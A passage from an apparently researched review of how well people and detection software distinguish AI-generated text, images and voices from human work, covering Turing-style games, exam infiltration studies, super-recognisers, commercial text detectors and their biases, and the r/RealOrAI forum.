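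Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built a system from ten years of one researcher's private messages and asked 20 of the researcher's friends and colleagues to play. When the real researcher and the system both took part, the interrogators chose the researcher in 13 of 20 rounds. In the other seven, they chose the system and took the real researcher for an impostor. In another ten rounds, a friend tried to imitate the absent researcher, and the interrogators chose the system over the friend seven times.

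Wellyanto and colleagues say that neither result differs reliably from chance. The rules also banned the most obvious check, which is to ask something like what the player had given the person for their birthday, because that would have made the game too easy. Players had to discuss a set topic instead, such as getting a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. In real life, a worried friend could ask the birthday question.

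### One partner, or a group

In the three-party game, the interrogator knows that one of the two witnesses is real. People online usually have one partner and no such guarantee, so two-party tests are closer to their situation. In a 2024 experiment by Jones and Bergen, which Temtsin and colleagues describe, people called GPT-4 human 54% of the time after five minutes of conversation. They called real people human 67% of the time and mistook the other third for machines.

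The largest test of this kind is an online game from 2023 called *Human or Not?*, which Wellyanto and colleagues summarise. More than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats with a person or a bot. They were right 68% of the time overall and 60% when the partner was a bot, so they must have been better at recognising people.

Group chats give similar results. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put 17 people and 19 language models into rooms of four. After three minutes of conversation, everyone, including the models, had to name the humans in the room without knowing how many there were. Participants sometimes mistook a model for a human, and Di Maio and colleagues conclude that people could still be identified, but not with certainty. Seventeen people are too few to show how often such mistakes happen.

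A much larger study had 786 people work in teams of three on a task by typed chat, and then say what they thought each teammate was. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* reports that participants labelled AI teammates as AI in 32% of judgements (217 of 685), and human teammates as AI in 28% (245 of 887). They rated the real people as seeming slightly more human on average (5.40 against 5.10), so they had noticed some difference, but it had little effect on the labels they chose.

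### Spoken conversation

Machines have done much worse in speech, at least up to 2025. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) had 28 people talk with nine voice systems, including those of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, mostly for 20 to 60 seconds. They then played recordings of these conversations, mixed with conversations between two people, to 397 listeners and asked whether the second speaker was human or a machine.

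Listeners took the voice systems for human 7% to 31% of the time, depending on the system. Although the systems clearly failed the test, listeners also mistook real people for machines 13% of the time in English and 30% in Chinese.

The design favoured the machines in two ways. Li and colleagues removed the conversations in which a system admitted to being an AI. They also left out many of the human conversations in which people interrupted each other, because many of the systems could not do that yet.

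The voice systems followed the conversation and made sense nearly as well as people did, but they were worse at rhythm, stress, showing emotion, and small details such as breaths and "um"s. Li and colleagues also made fake conversations by having text-to-speech software read scripts, and these fooled listeners more often than most of the voice systems did. A live system therefore needs more than a good synthetic voice, because it also has to decide how to react. Reading a single sentence doesn't require that, which may be why Lavan's listeners accepted more than half of the voice clones they heard do so as human.

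Familiarity with AI seems to help. The listeners who knew AI best were right 78.8% of the time, and those who knew it least 64.2%. But all of them heard recordings and could not ask questions, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would do on a phone call. It also doesn't cover the voice systems of 2026.

### People taken for bots on the phone

Callers also mistake call-centre workers for machines. Slashdot's *Call Center Workers Are Tired of Being Mistaken for AI* quotes a Bloomberg report from June 2025 about Jessica Lindsey, who answers calls for American Express through the outsourcing company Concentrix. Customers ask her whether she is an AI, or shout at her to put them through to a representative. They have usually just struggled through an automated menu when they hear her reading from an approved script.

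The suspicion is understandable, because the script removes the cues that callers would use to tell a person from a machine. In Futurism's report on the same story, Nell Geiser of the Communications Workers of America, a union, says that electronic monitoring has let employers check every word an agent uses since the 1990s, and that software can now flag the wrong tone of voice. Another worker, Seth, described a caller who questioned him as if to see whether he would "glitch". The most successful interrogators in Jones and Bergen's games did roughly the same, but a worker who risks being fired for leaving the script would struggle to pass such a test.

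According to the Bloomberg passage in NextDraft's *Human Resources*, Lindsey tries to prove to callers that she is human by coughing or giggling, which she thinks AI can't copy, and by asking what they would like her to say. Li's results suggest that such noises were a fairly good sign of a person in 2025. But a developer can add a recorded cough to a voice system, and callers who learn to trust coughs would then be easier to fool.

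These are a few workers' accounts, and they don't show how often callers make the mistake. The question of whether an agent is human will come up more in California, where customers will have the right to speak to a human agent from January 1, 2027. Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, says that companies must provide one within 15 minutes or schedule a conversation within one business day. Customers who use this right may still doubt that an agent reading from a script is a person.

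## What the experiments show when pooled, and when nobody is warned

People did much worse than guessing in some of these experiments and quite well in others. To see what the recent results show together, Ramos searched Scopus, a large index of academic publications, for papers from 2025 and the first months of 2026 that tested whether people can recognise AI output. The search returned 22,541 records, sorted by relevance, and he stopped screening after the first 1,200 because none of the last hundred qualified. Thirty studies reported the two figures he required, the share of right answers and the number of people judging. Their materials included restaurant reviews, radiology reports, phone wallpapers and half-marathon training plans.

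Accuracy ranged from 28% to 100%. In 17 studies, with 2,285 participants in all, the researchers doubted that people could do better than chance. In six, with 916 participants, they concluded that people could. In the other seven, they took no clear position.

A count like this partly reflects how researchers chose to describe their results. Barrington's listeners judged most of the clones and most of the real voices correctly, but her study is among the 17 because she and her colleagues called people "poorly equipped" to detect clones. Lavan's study is among the six, although her listeners could not tell clones from real speakers and did well only with generic voices. Of the 916 participants in the six favourable studies, 576 came from one experiment. Szabó, Krizsai and Deme (2026) asked Hungarian speakers whether a person or a machine had written short narratives, and they were right 66%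 of the time.

The lowest figure, 28%, measures something different from the rest. It is the probability that the 20 university instructors in Alkhofi (2025) recognised a machine translation from English into Arabic. They therefore mistook machine translations for human work about 72% of the time, but the figure doesn't show how often they mistook a student's translation for a machine's. Alkhofi found the result significantly worse than guessing, rather than no better than chance.

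### Why there is no overall average

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate, giving more weight to the more precise studies. Ramos did not do one because the studies differed too much in their materials, participants and measures. He did calculate a rough average of 58% for seven studies of application statements and academic writing, weighted by the number of raters.

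He drew a 95% confidence interval around each accuracy figure. Four studies supplied two results each, so there were 34 intervals. Eight lay wholly above 50%, one lay wholly below, and 25 included 50%.

These intervals make it hard for a small study to show better-than-chance accuracy. Ramos used the number of raters as the sample size, as if each rater had made one judgement, so a result counts as better than chance only if it exceeds 50% by about 98/√n percentage points, where n is the number of raters. A study needs about 60% accuracy with 100 raters and about 85% with eight. With two or three raters, even a perfect score falls below the threshold.

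Two very different results both have intervals that include 50%, the score expected from guessing. In Holyoak (2026), two expert poets both picked out an AI-generated poem, which two people guessing would do one time in four. In Goodman and colleagues (2025), two raters of application statements for physical therapy courses scored 97% and 99%, and a score of 99% requires judging dozens of statements. Luck can explain the poets' result but cannot plausibly explain the raters' scores.

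The method can also make a result look more precise than it is, because it ignores the number of items. The Velásquez-Salamanca study had 161 participants but only two real photographs of each type. Adding participants would not show whether other photographs would have produced the same result.

All three voice results in the review were above chance, as were three of the seven image results and two of the 24 text results. This suggests that voices are the easiest to judge and text the hardest, but the ranking is uncertain. Seven of the 30 studies had between two and eight raters, and all seven were about text. One of the three voice results must come from Lavan's generic voices, since her listeners judged clones with only about 52% accuracy.

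### What earlier meta-analyses found

Others have calculated pooled averages, mostly for older generators. In *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024) combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Accuracy averaged 55.5%, with an interval from 48.9% to 62.1%, so they concluded that people were not reliably better than chance. In *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) combined 36 studies of still faces with 13,197 participants. Accuracy averaged 56.1%, and they concluded that people were better than chance.

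The two averages differ by about half a percentage point, yet the conclusions are opposite. Whether an average of 56% counts as better than chance depends on how precisely researchers can estimate it, and 56% is poor either way. Stockner's team found large differences between studies and Diel's intervals are wide, which are reasons not to read much into either average.

Diel's team also calculated odds ratios from a partly different set of results, which gave an accuracy of only 39%. The two figures may differ because people lean towards answering "real". Someone who recognises 39% of fakes and 72% of genuine items is right 55.5% of the time when there are equal numbers of each. Stockner and colleagues found that people were more accurate on real faces than on fake ones, which is consistent with this explanation.

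Diel's average accuracy was 62% for audio, 57% for video, 53% for images and 52% for text. Ramos found the same order for the three types he covered, but Diel's confidence interval for audio runs from 38% to 83%, so this is only weak support for his ranking. *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (2025) tested audio, images and text in one survey of 3,002 people in the United States, Germany and China. Images were the hardest, with accuracy below 50%, and people did slightly better on text and audio.

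Help such as feedback raised accuracy to about 65% in Diel's analysis and 62% in Stockner's. But *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025), which reviewed 40 studies published by the end of 2023, found that attempts to help had mixed results. The studies used such different measures that their findings were hard to compare.

### When people have no reason to look

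In most of these experiments, participants knew to expect AI items, while a person scrolling past a profile picture usually has no such warning. Truth-default theory, developed by the communication researcher Timothy Levine to explain how people respond to lies, suggests that a warning makes a large difference, because people rarely question what they see and hear until something makes them suspicious. This habit is sensible where most things are genuine, but it leaves people vulnerable to good fakes.

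Catching a fake in daily life therefore requires someone to become suspicious and then judge correctly. An experimenter who announces that half the items are AI has already made participants suspicious, so the experiment measures only the second step. Suppose that one reader in ten would become suspicious without a prompt, and that suspicious readers recognise 60% of AI texts. Readers would then catch 6% of AI texts in daily life, compared with 60% in a laboratory test.

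One study in Ramos compared warned and unwarned participants. Kober, Streit and Wood (2026) had women chat by text with virtual characters, some controlled by an AI and some by a human experimenter. Participants who knew in advance that their partner might be a chatbot identified it correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who weren't warned.

The gap is large, but the study had only 21 participants. By Ramos's method, taking 21 raters for each figure, the intervals are about 64% to 95% with the warning and 32% to 71% without it, so they overlap. The unwarned women also had to answer the question after the conversation, when it was too late to ask the other party anything, and they may have missed cues because they weren't looking for any.

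In a University of Passau study described by Haimerl (2026), 948 British people rated answers attributed to public figures without knowing that a language model had written some of them. They rated the imitations as more authentic, coherent and relevant than the real answers. A high authenticity rating may mean only that an answer sounds like the public figure, not that the reader thinks a human wrote it, but that resemblance is what matters to someone who wants to attribute false statements to a politician.

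### AI answers among real exam scripts

Universities are a good place to test unwarned readers because markers read closely and have a professional reason to notice cheating. *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) describes such a test at the University of Reading. In the summer of 2023, the researchers used 33 fake student accounts to submit 63 scripts written by GPT-4 to five take-home undergraduate psychology exams, for which real students submitted 1,134 scripts. They left GPT-4's text unchanged, apart from deleting reference lists and adding some basic formatting to the essays.

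The markers didn't know about the test, but ChatGPT was in the news every day, and the department's misconduct guidance asked them to look out for answers that seemed "too good to be true", material the course hadn't covered, and references that didn't support the claims. They raised concerns about four of the 63 AI scripts (6%), all of which contained short answers, and mentioned AI in only two cases (3%). No marker questioned any of the 17 essays, even though software compared each one with a large database of sources. On average, the AI scripts earned marks about half a degree class above the students'.

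Reporting a script is a bigger step than ticking "AI" in an experiment, because it can start a misconduct case. A marker with a mild suspicion might reasonably keep quiet, so 6% probably understates how many scripts raised doubts. The detection figures also cover only the AI scripts, so nobody can calculate a d′ from them. If markers had also reported 6% of the real students' scripts, they would have shown no ability to tell the two apart.

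A later test at ETH Zurich makes it less likely that markers missed GPT-4's work because it was good, as its high marks might suggest. In *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading*, Ding, Soldà and colleagues (2025) slipped answers by two 2024 models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, into two take-home exams in a third-year algorithms course, which had 134 and 122 student submissions. GPT-4o narrowly failed both exams, beating only 18% of the students on the first and 6% on the second. o1-preview passed both and beat more than half the students on the second.

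Each of the eight exercises was marked separately, and the grader of only one became suspicious. The others said they could not tell the AI answers from students' work even after Ding's team had told them which ones they were. So weak AI answers went unnoticed along with strong ones. Graders did find the models' confident but wrong arguments slow to disprove, but they didn't take this as a sign of a machine, perhaps because students also write confident but wrong proofs.

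Ding's team had made the task harder by generating three answers to each exercise, keeping the best and lightly editing it. They removed repeated questions, surplus headings, visible working-out and most bullet points, because they thought the unedited answers were easy to recognise. A cheating student could do the same in a few minutes. Tsay (2025), in *The Impact Of Generative AI On Academic Integrity Of Authentic Assessments*, reports similar results from experiments at two British universities, where markers generally could not distinguish work with AI input from work without it.

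Students sat all of these exams at home, so the supposedly human scripts may have included some AI work. That makes the comparison between AI and student marks less reliable, but it doesn't affect the finding that markers rarely noticed the scripts the researchers knew were written by AI.

### What an average near 50% can hide

An average near 50% shows that one group of people did about as well as guessing on one set of items, but some of those items may have been easy. In research that the University of Florida (2026) describes, people were at chance on still pictures of faces but judged about two thirds of videos correctly, apparently because they noticed odd movement, expressions and timing. Averaging the two results would hide that difference. In Chow, McGugin and Gauthier (2026), 250 participants averaged 61% on faces, but some were consistently better than others.

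An average can also hide a systematic error on some items, as Nightingale and Farid's 48% did for White faces. In a similar case from Ramos's review, Saucier and colleagues (2026) asked 565 Americans to tell bots from people on social media. The participants performed at chance overall, but one of the study's two results was the only one in the review reliably below 50%.

Average accuracy in laboratory experiments also doesn't carry over to places where AI work is rare. The share of items that are AI-generated, called the base rate, is usually half in experiments but was about 5% at Reading, assuming the students wrote their own answers. A marker there who never suspected anyone would therefore have judged about 95% of the scripts correctly while missing every AI one.

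Suspicious markers could have done far more harm. Fiedler and Döpke (2025) tested 63 university lecturers on academic texts, and the lecturers recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones, slightly better than chance. If equally accurate markers had reported every script they thought was AI, they would have caught about 36 of Reading's 63 AI scripts and wrongly reported about 408 real students, or 11 for every AI script they caught.

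## Detection by practised people and by software

Some people and some software recognise AI work much better than the lecturers Fiedler and Döpke tested, but their success depends heavily on the kind of material and the model that produced it.

### People with a good eye for faces

In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, the psychologist Katie Gray and colleagues compared 283 super-recognisers, who have exceptional memory for faces, with 381 ordinary viewers. The AI faces came from StyleGAN3, the successor to the generator in Miller's experiment.

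Some participants saw one face at a time for up to ten seconds and answered "real" or "not real". Others saw an AI face beside a photograph and picked the AI one. In each experiment, some groups first had about five minutes of training. The researchers pointed out flaws in six AI faces, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, and then gave feedback on ten practice answers.

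In the table, the first three columns of figures come from the single faces and the last from the pairs. A negative c means a leaning towards "real" (the paper uses the opposite sign).

| Group | AI faces recognised | d′ | c | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 41% | 0.02 | −0.32 | 54% |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 64% | 0.74 | +0.02 | 64% |
| Ordinary viewers, untrained | 31% | −0.49 | −0.34 | 42% |
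| Ordinary viewers, trained | 51% | −0.07 | 0.00 | 48% |

Without training, super-recognisers performed at chance and ordinary viewers showed AI hyperrealism. Haste doesn't explain the gap between them, because a second untrained group of ordinary viewers took as long over each face as the super-recognisers did and scored almost the same as the first group. Ordinary viewers who had been trained only reached chance. Trained super-recognisers did better than chance but still missed more than a third of the AI faces. The trained and untrained groups were different people, so the study didn't measure how much any individual improved.

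Gray and colleagues expected super-recognisers to gain less from the training if they were already good at noticing flaws. They gained at least as much as the others, so the researchers think super-recognisers rely on something else. This fits Dunn and colleagues' finding that super-recognisers were less easily misled by how familiar or memorable a face seemed. Effort may matter too, since Dunn's super-recognisers beat a typical sample by 15% but a group of keen, higher-performing volunteers by only 7%.

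The advantage may not be specific to faces. Chow, McGugin and Gauthier (2026), in *Domain-general object recognition predicts human ability to tell real from AI-generated faces*, showed 250 people in the United States 75 pairs of faces, each a photograph beside a StyleGAN face, most of them for a second and a half. A hundred of them repeated the test a week later, and Vanderbilt University's *New study examines why some people can more easily detect AI imagery* (2026) reports that their performance was stable.

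The same people took tests of recognising unfamiliar faces and of telling apart invented objects that nobody has practised with. Skill with the objects predicted skill at spotting AI faces, with a weight of 0.49, where 0 means no link. After the researchers allowed for this, face recognition added nothing to the prediction (−0.01). In a second study of 250 people, object recognition again predicted success (0.40) and intelligence added nothing.

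The contrast between objects and faces is shaky. Chow's team analysed 250 people after leaving out everyone who had failed an attention check. When they instead analysed the first 250 to take part, including those who had failed, the weights were 0.17 for objects and 0.16 for faces, according to the paper's supplement, though the two groups had 218 people in common. The two abilities are also so closely correlated (about 0.8) that it is hard for any model to separate their effects. In a Taiwanese study, *Subjective Face Recognition Ability Is Linked to Objective Face Memory*, people who reported less trouble recognising faces were better at identifying real ones, which suggests that skill with faces does matter. Gray and colleagues note that super-recognisers also do well on tests without faces, so a general visual ability could explain much of this.

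Chow and colleagues used an older generator because they expected that nearly everyone would be guessing with newer faces. Gauthier (2026), in *Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent*, later compared faces from ChatGPT-4o with poor webcam photographs and again linked people's judgements to object recognition.

### Skill and suspicion

The share of fakes that people catch is a poor measure of how well training works, because anyone can raise it by calling more items fake. In the earlier example, the suspicious judge caught more AI items than the trusting one, but the two differed only in their response bias, c.

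Gray's training changed both c and d′. If it had only removed the ordinary viewers' leaning towards "real" and left their d′ at −0.49, then by the signal detection formulas they would have recognised about 40% of AI faces and wrongly rejected about 60% of photographs. The trained viewers recognised 51% of the AI faces and rejected about 51% of the photographs, as calculated from their average d′ and c. Roughly half of their 20-point gain in catching AI faces therefore came from greater suspicion and the rest from better judgement. They also rejected slightly more photographs than the untrained viewers (about 46%). Among super-recognisers, skill improved enough to offset the greater suspicion, and the trained and untrained groups both rejected about 37% of photographs.

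Earlier attempts at training had mixed results. Nightingale and Farid raised accuracy by about ten percentage points by pointing out flaws and giving feedback after every face. In a 2023 experiment by Bray and colleagues, described in Gray's paper, three kinds of training each produced about 60% accuracy, compared with 51% for an untrained group, but the difference was not reliable. A newer course improved ordinary viewers' performance for at least 20 days.

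Teaching people to look for flaws may lead them to reject real things, which have flaws too. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) showed 136 people photographs of the kind customers send with complaints, such as a damaged parcel or spoiled food, mixed with imitations by six recent image generators. Participants mistook 35.8% of the real photographs for AI images and 34.6% of the AI images for real photographs. Their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.76, with no overall bias toward either answer.

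Their leaning changed with the subject, however. They rejected 51% of the real receipts and missed 29% of the fake ones, but they rejected 31% of the real pictures of damaged electronics and missed 43% of the fakes. Sensitivity was similar for both (d′ of 0.52 and 0.66), while c was +0.29 for receipts and −0.16 for electronics. People who rejected a real receipt pointed to creases, warped edges and crooked print, which are normal on thin till paper. Tan and colleagues conclude that telling people to watch for odd text would not help, since they already do. People need to learn what ordinary imperfections look like.

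### Readers who write with chatbots

The best results by human judges come from a very small group of readers. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paid freelancers to read articles from American newspapers and magazines, mixed with AI articles written to the same titles. Four of the first five people they tested never used language models, or never used them for writing. They recognised 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 52% of the human ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.1.

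The fifth person edited AI text every day and got nearly everything right. The researchers recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, who all did well. Without training or feedback, the five recognised an average of 93% of the AI articles and flagged 3% of the human ones as AI, a d′ above 3.

These five judged 300 articles in all, half of them written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro, all models from 2024. The researchers had reworded or disguised some of the AI articles. The majority verdict was wrong on one article, an o1-pro text judged to be human work, so it did not mislabel any human-written article.

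Each reader explained every judgement. The table gives the cues that they mentioned most often, whether or not the judgement was right.

| Cue | Share of explanations | What readers took as a sign of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53% | Favourite words such as "crucial" and "testament" |
| Sentence structure | 36% | Set patterns, such as always listing three things |
| Grammar and punctuation | 25% | No mistakes, little variety |
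| Originality | 24% | Safe writing without humour or surprise |
| Quotations | 22% | Every speaker sounds formal and alike |
| Clarity | 20% | Too much explanation |

Both groups paid attention to vocabulary, but the inexperienced readers suspected any fancy word, while the experienced ones knew which words the models overuse. The inexperienced readers also attributed any neutral tone to AI, which led them to accuse many human authors. The inexperienced readers were nearly as confident as the experienced ones (4.0 against 4.4 out of 5).

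Experience with a particular kind of text may also explain the high scores of the two expert poets and the two admissions raters in Ramos's review. Russell's readers could not have scored as they did by luck, but there were only five of them. They were also judging whole articles by professional writers with editors, which give a reader more evidence than a dating profile or a student's exam answer.

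A majority verdict also hides differences between the readers. One of the five wrongly flagged 12% of the human articles, and another missed 41% of the AI ones. An editor who hired one experienced reader could not know in advance how good that reader would be. Pooling worked because the five noticed different things. Only one had noticed that AI articles reuse the same names, although about two thirds of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude included an Emily or a Sarah. The five also voted without seeing one another's answers, unlike people in an online community. Pooling can't correct a mistake that the whole group shares, and studies disagree about whether it helps ordinary viewers judge faces.

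Russell and colleagues tested whether the skill could be reduced to a list of cues. They asked the five readers to write down what they looked for, compiled the answers into a guide, and gave it to GPT-4o. Without the guide, GPT-4o recognised 71% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 7% of the human ones. With it, the figures were 76% and 9%. Sensitivity (d′) was about 2 in both cases, so the guide made the model more likely to label any article as AI but no better at telling the two apart.

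### Why learned cues stop working

One of Russell's five readers recognised 87%, 100% and 93% of the AI articles in the first three sets. After OpenAI released o1-pro, the same reader recognised only 17% of its articles. This reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used plenty of both. Another reader relied heavily on words that ChatGPT often uses and had never used Claude. On the set with Claude's articles, this reader recognised only 80% of the AI texts and mistook 30% of the human ones for AI. Cues that do not fit the model in use can therefore cause both kinds of error.

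Flaws in images stop being useful sooner than most cues, because developers fix them. Gray's paper describes two attempts to teach people to spot morphed passport photographs, which blend two people's faces so that both can use the document. Training worked in one, where the pictures still had blurred hair and jawlines. In the other, different researchers removed those traces and taught people subtler signs, such as smooth skin, and the training made no difference.

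AI faces may also have become harder for super-recognisers to detect as generators improved. The super-recognisers in Dunn's study did better than chance on StyleGAN2 faces, while those in Gray's study, without training, were at chance on StyleGAN3 faces. Gray and colleagues attribute the difference to the better generator, which is probably right, although the two studies also used different pictures. They expect training to help less as the remaining flaws disappear.

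The other three of Russell's readers still recognised at least 93% of the o1-pro articles. They relied on several signs at once, such as how an argument flowed or whether the quotations sounded like speech. Using the models every day probably helped as well, since it shows a reader what current output looks like. Feedback in an experiment gives readers a brief version of this exposure. It helped Milička's readers but not Jakesch's, and it can only teach cues for the generator that produced the examples.

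### How detection software works

Text detectors use two main methods. One is a trained classifier, a neural network that has learned from a large collection of texts marked as human or AI. The commercial detectors Pangram and Originality.ai work this way. Pangram's makers also repeatedly train it on the human texts it is most likely to flag by mistake.

The other method uses a language model to measure how predictable a text is. A model writes by choosing likely words, so its own output should be predictable. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and detectors often combine it with burstiness, which is how much perplexity varies from sentence to sentence. GPTZero, another commercial detector, relies on these two measures.

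This second method can mistake published work for machine output, because language models also find text from their own training data predictable, as the computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch explains in NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026). He thinks this could be what happened to the science blogger Janelle Shane, who ran a passage from her own 2019 book through a detector in late 2022. The detector reported 98.7% confidence that a machine had written it.

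Many image detectors are also trained classifiers. Some learn the traces that a generator leaves in the pixels, or in the pattern of fine and coarse detail across the picture, and these work best on GAN images. Others start from a network that already represents the general content of pictures, and these carry over better to images from diffusion models. A third kind learns only the statistical properties of real photographs and flags images that depart from them, so it needs no AI images for training.

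### What tests of text detectors find

The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three text detectors. Its human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all published before ChatGPT existed. Its AI texts came from the 2026 models Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models wrote half of these texts from a simple request and the other half after reading five passages by one of the human authors, whose style they had to imitate.

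| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged, of 495 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Simple AI passages missed, of 297 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| AI imitations missed, of 297 | 30 | 32 | 53 |

Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false positives were fiction. All three detectors did worst on imitations of scientific writing, missing about a quarter or more of them. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages by Gemini.

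A detector with a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.6% could produce no false positives in 495 passages, and the rate could be higher still if the detector tends to flag several passages by the same author. Even a rate of 0.6% is far better than most people manage. At that rate, software would have wrongly flagged about seven of the 1,134 student scripts at Reading, compared with about 408 for markers as accurate as the lecturers. The rate may be different for students, though, because they write differently from established authors and their exam answers can be much shorter than 500 words. Pangram's chief executive told NPR that it can make mistakes, particularly on short texts.

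Detectors also varied widely in other tests. The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near-perfect results in AI text detection tests, study reveals* describes a University of Chicago study of 1,992 human passages, from restaurant reviews to novels, in which Pangram, a commercial tool, was nearly flawless and others were clearly weaker. In Russell's study, Pangram recognised 98% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 2% of the human ones, while GPTZero recognised 85% and wrongly flagged fewer than 1%. RADAR, a free detector, recognised only 15% of the AI articles. A report that "an AI detector" flagged a text is therefore of little use unless it names the detector.

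Texts that are partly AI are harder to assess. In a June 2026 study described by NPR, Pangram correctly identified the AI use in 37 of the 40 papers that mixed human and AI writing. Lucky Atamhenwan ran 81 essays with varying amounts of AI text through Turnitin, the detector built into many universities' marking systems. According to Times Higher Education's *'Inconsistent' AI detection 'should prompt assessment rethink'* (2026), the results suggest that detectors may overstate light use of AI and understate heavy use. A detector could therefore exaggerate AI use by a student who asked a chatbot to fix a few sentences, and understate it for one who asked for most of the essay.

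Editing AI text, or training a model to write like a particular person, makes the result harder to detect, and *Trusting AI to detect AI* (2026) concludes that current tools are not fit for high-stakes assessment. Detectors also become outdated, as do the cues people rely on. The University of Kentucky warns in an evidence summary that detectors' performance shifts as companies release and alter language models, often in much less than a semester.

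### Writers whom software flags more often

An average false-positive rate can hide a higher rate for some groups. In 2023 Liang and colleagues found that several popular detectors were more likely to flag texts by people writing in English as a second language, probably because such texts tend to have low perplexity and burstiness, which the detectors use as signs of AI.

Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, describe how Turnitin then checked its own detector and reported a significant difference between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words, which is below the minimum length it recommends. Turnitin has an obvious interest in that result, which covers only its own product. *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* notes that no maker claims its detector is free of bias against particular groups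 of authors or writing styles.

Some autistic writers have said that people or software mistake their writing for AI output. Chambers and Kelley tested this for software, using about 60,000 Reddit posts, some from 13 forums for autistic people and the rest from 12 general forums with similar personal stories. A detector that OpenAI released in 2019 flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. The autism posts were shorter on average, and detectors tend to flag short texts more, so the researchers repeated the test with posts cut to exactly 300 words. The detector then flagged 1.7% and 1.2%.

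That is about five extra false alarms per thousand posts, if humans wrote all the posts. The difference is statistically reliable, but the detector was built to recognise GPT-2, and modern commercial detectors may behave differently. Chambers and Kelley also could not be sure who was autistic. They think the true gap may be larger, because some autistic people will have posted in the general forums and some non-autistic people in the autism forums. But some posts date from after ChatGPT's release, so a few flags may have been correct.

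The cause is also unclear. People often describe autistic writing as formal or repetitive, which should make it predictable, yet posts from the two sets of forums had almost the same perplexity and burstiness. The result is a good reason to test current detectors on autistic writers' work, but it doesn't show how large the bias is today.

### People and software on the same pictures

Tan and colleagues gave the same pictures to four general-purpose AI models from 2025 that can examine images: GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL. Each judged 200 photographs and 1,200 AI images. None mistook a photograph for an AI image, but on average they missed 56% of the AI images. On pictures from the hardest generator, Gemini-3-Pro-Image, they missed 94%, while people missed about half.

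In one sense, the models were better judges than the people. When the researchers used each model's answers and confidence to rank the images by how likely they were to be synthetic, Gemini 3 Flash placed an AI image above a photograph 81% of the time, compared with 69% for people. The model could separate the two kinds fairly well, but it called a picture synthetic only when the evidence was very strong. It is therefore unlikely to accuse an honest customer with a real complaint, but it is also nearly useless for catching a competent forger.

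Three detectors built for images did even worse. One identified none of the 1,200 AI images, and the others identified 1% and 9%. They labelled nearly all the photographs as real, but so would a program that always answered "real". Two of them, from 2020 and 2023, had probably learned the traces of generators that few people still use. Tan's team did not test the commercial image detectors of 2026.

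People and models also made different mistakes. One AI image showed burnt toast served with fresh diced tomatoes. A participant judged it fake because nobody would plate burnt food like that, while all four models classified it as real with high confidence. The models' comments mostly listed general qualities, such as natural lighting, that would fit almost any photograph. The models tended to fail on the same pictures, and all four missed 39% of the AI images, so agreement among several models is weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges.

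### When people see a detector's verdict

Since their errors differ, people and software might do better together. Tan and colleagues calculated that on 18.8% of the images, people were right when most of the models were wrong, and on 10.4%, the models were right when most of the people were wrong. On another 15.2%, both were wrong. But nobody in the experiment saw anyone else's verdict, so these figures measure only the potential gain. To achieve it, a person would have to know when to overrule the software.

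The models' stated confidence would not help people decide when to defer to them. People in Tan's experiment were right 82% of the time when they were completely certain. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time when its confidence was 5 out of 7 but only 29% of the time when it was 7, partly because so many of the images were fakes that it confidently called real.

The best algorithms now beat typical people at deciding whether two photographs of real faces show the same person, and Gray's paper notes that a person who checks the algorithm's answer can introduce errors. Gray and colleagues suggest having trained super-recognisers do the checking, but nobody has yet tried this with AI faces.

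People already act on text detectors' scores, sometimes against named authors. Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, told NPR that some detectors could help overwhelmed editors as long as the editors check the findings. But an editor who only rereads the flagged text, now expecting to find signs of AI, may do no better than Russell's inexperienced readers, who flagged about half of the human articles as AI without a detector to prompt them.

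## Online communities that judge together

Russell's five readers voted separately, so one reader's mistake could not sway the others. Online, people more often judge in a public thread, where they can read earlier comments. On the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI, members post photographs, videos, digital art and sound clips, and others argue about whether each one is real or AI-made. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*, analysed about a year of the forum's activity, up to April 2026.

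### How the forum learns the answer

Members must mark each post "help" if they don't know whether the item is real and want an opinion, or "guess" if they know the answer and are testing the others. Nobody may reveal the answer to a "guess" post in the comments. After 12 hours, a bot publishes a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly the comments point to AI. It also asks the poster for the answer by private message and publishes it. The score is therefore based on comments from people who had seen neither the score nor the answer.

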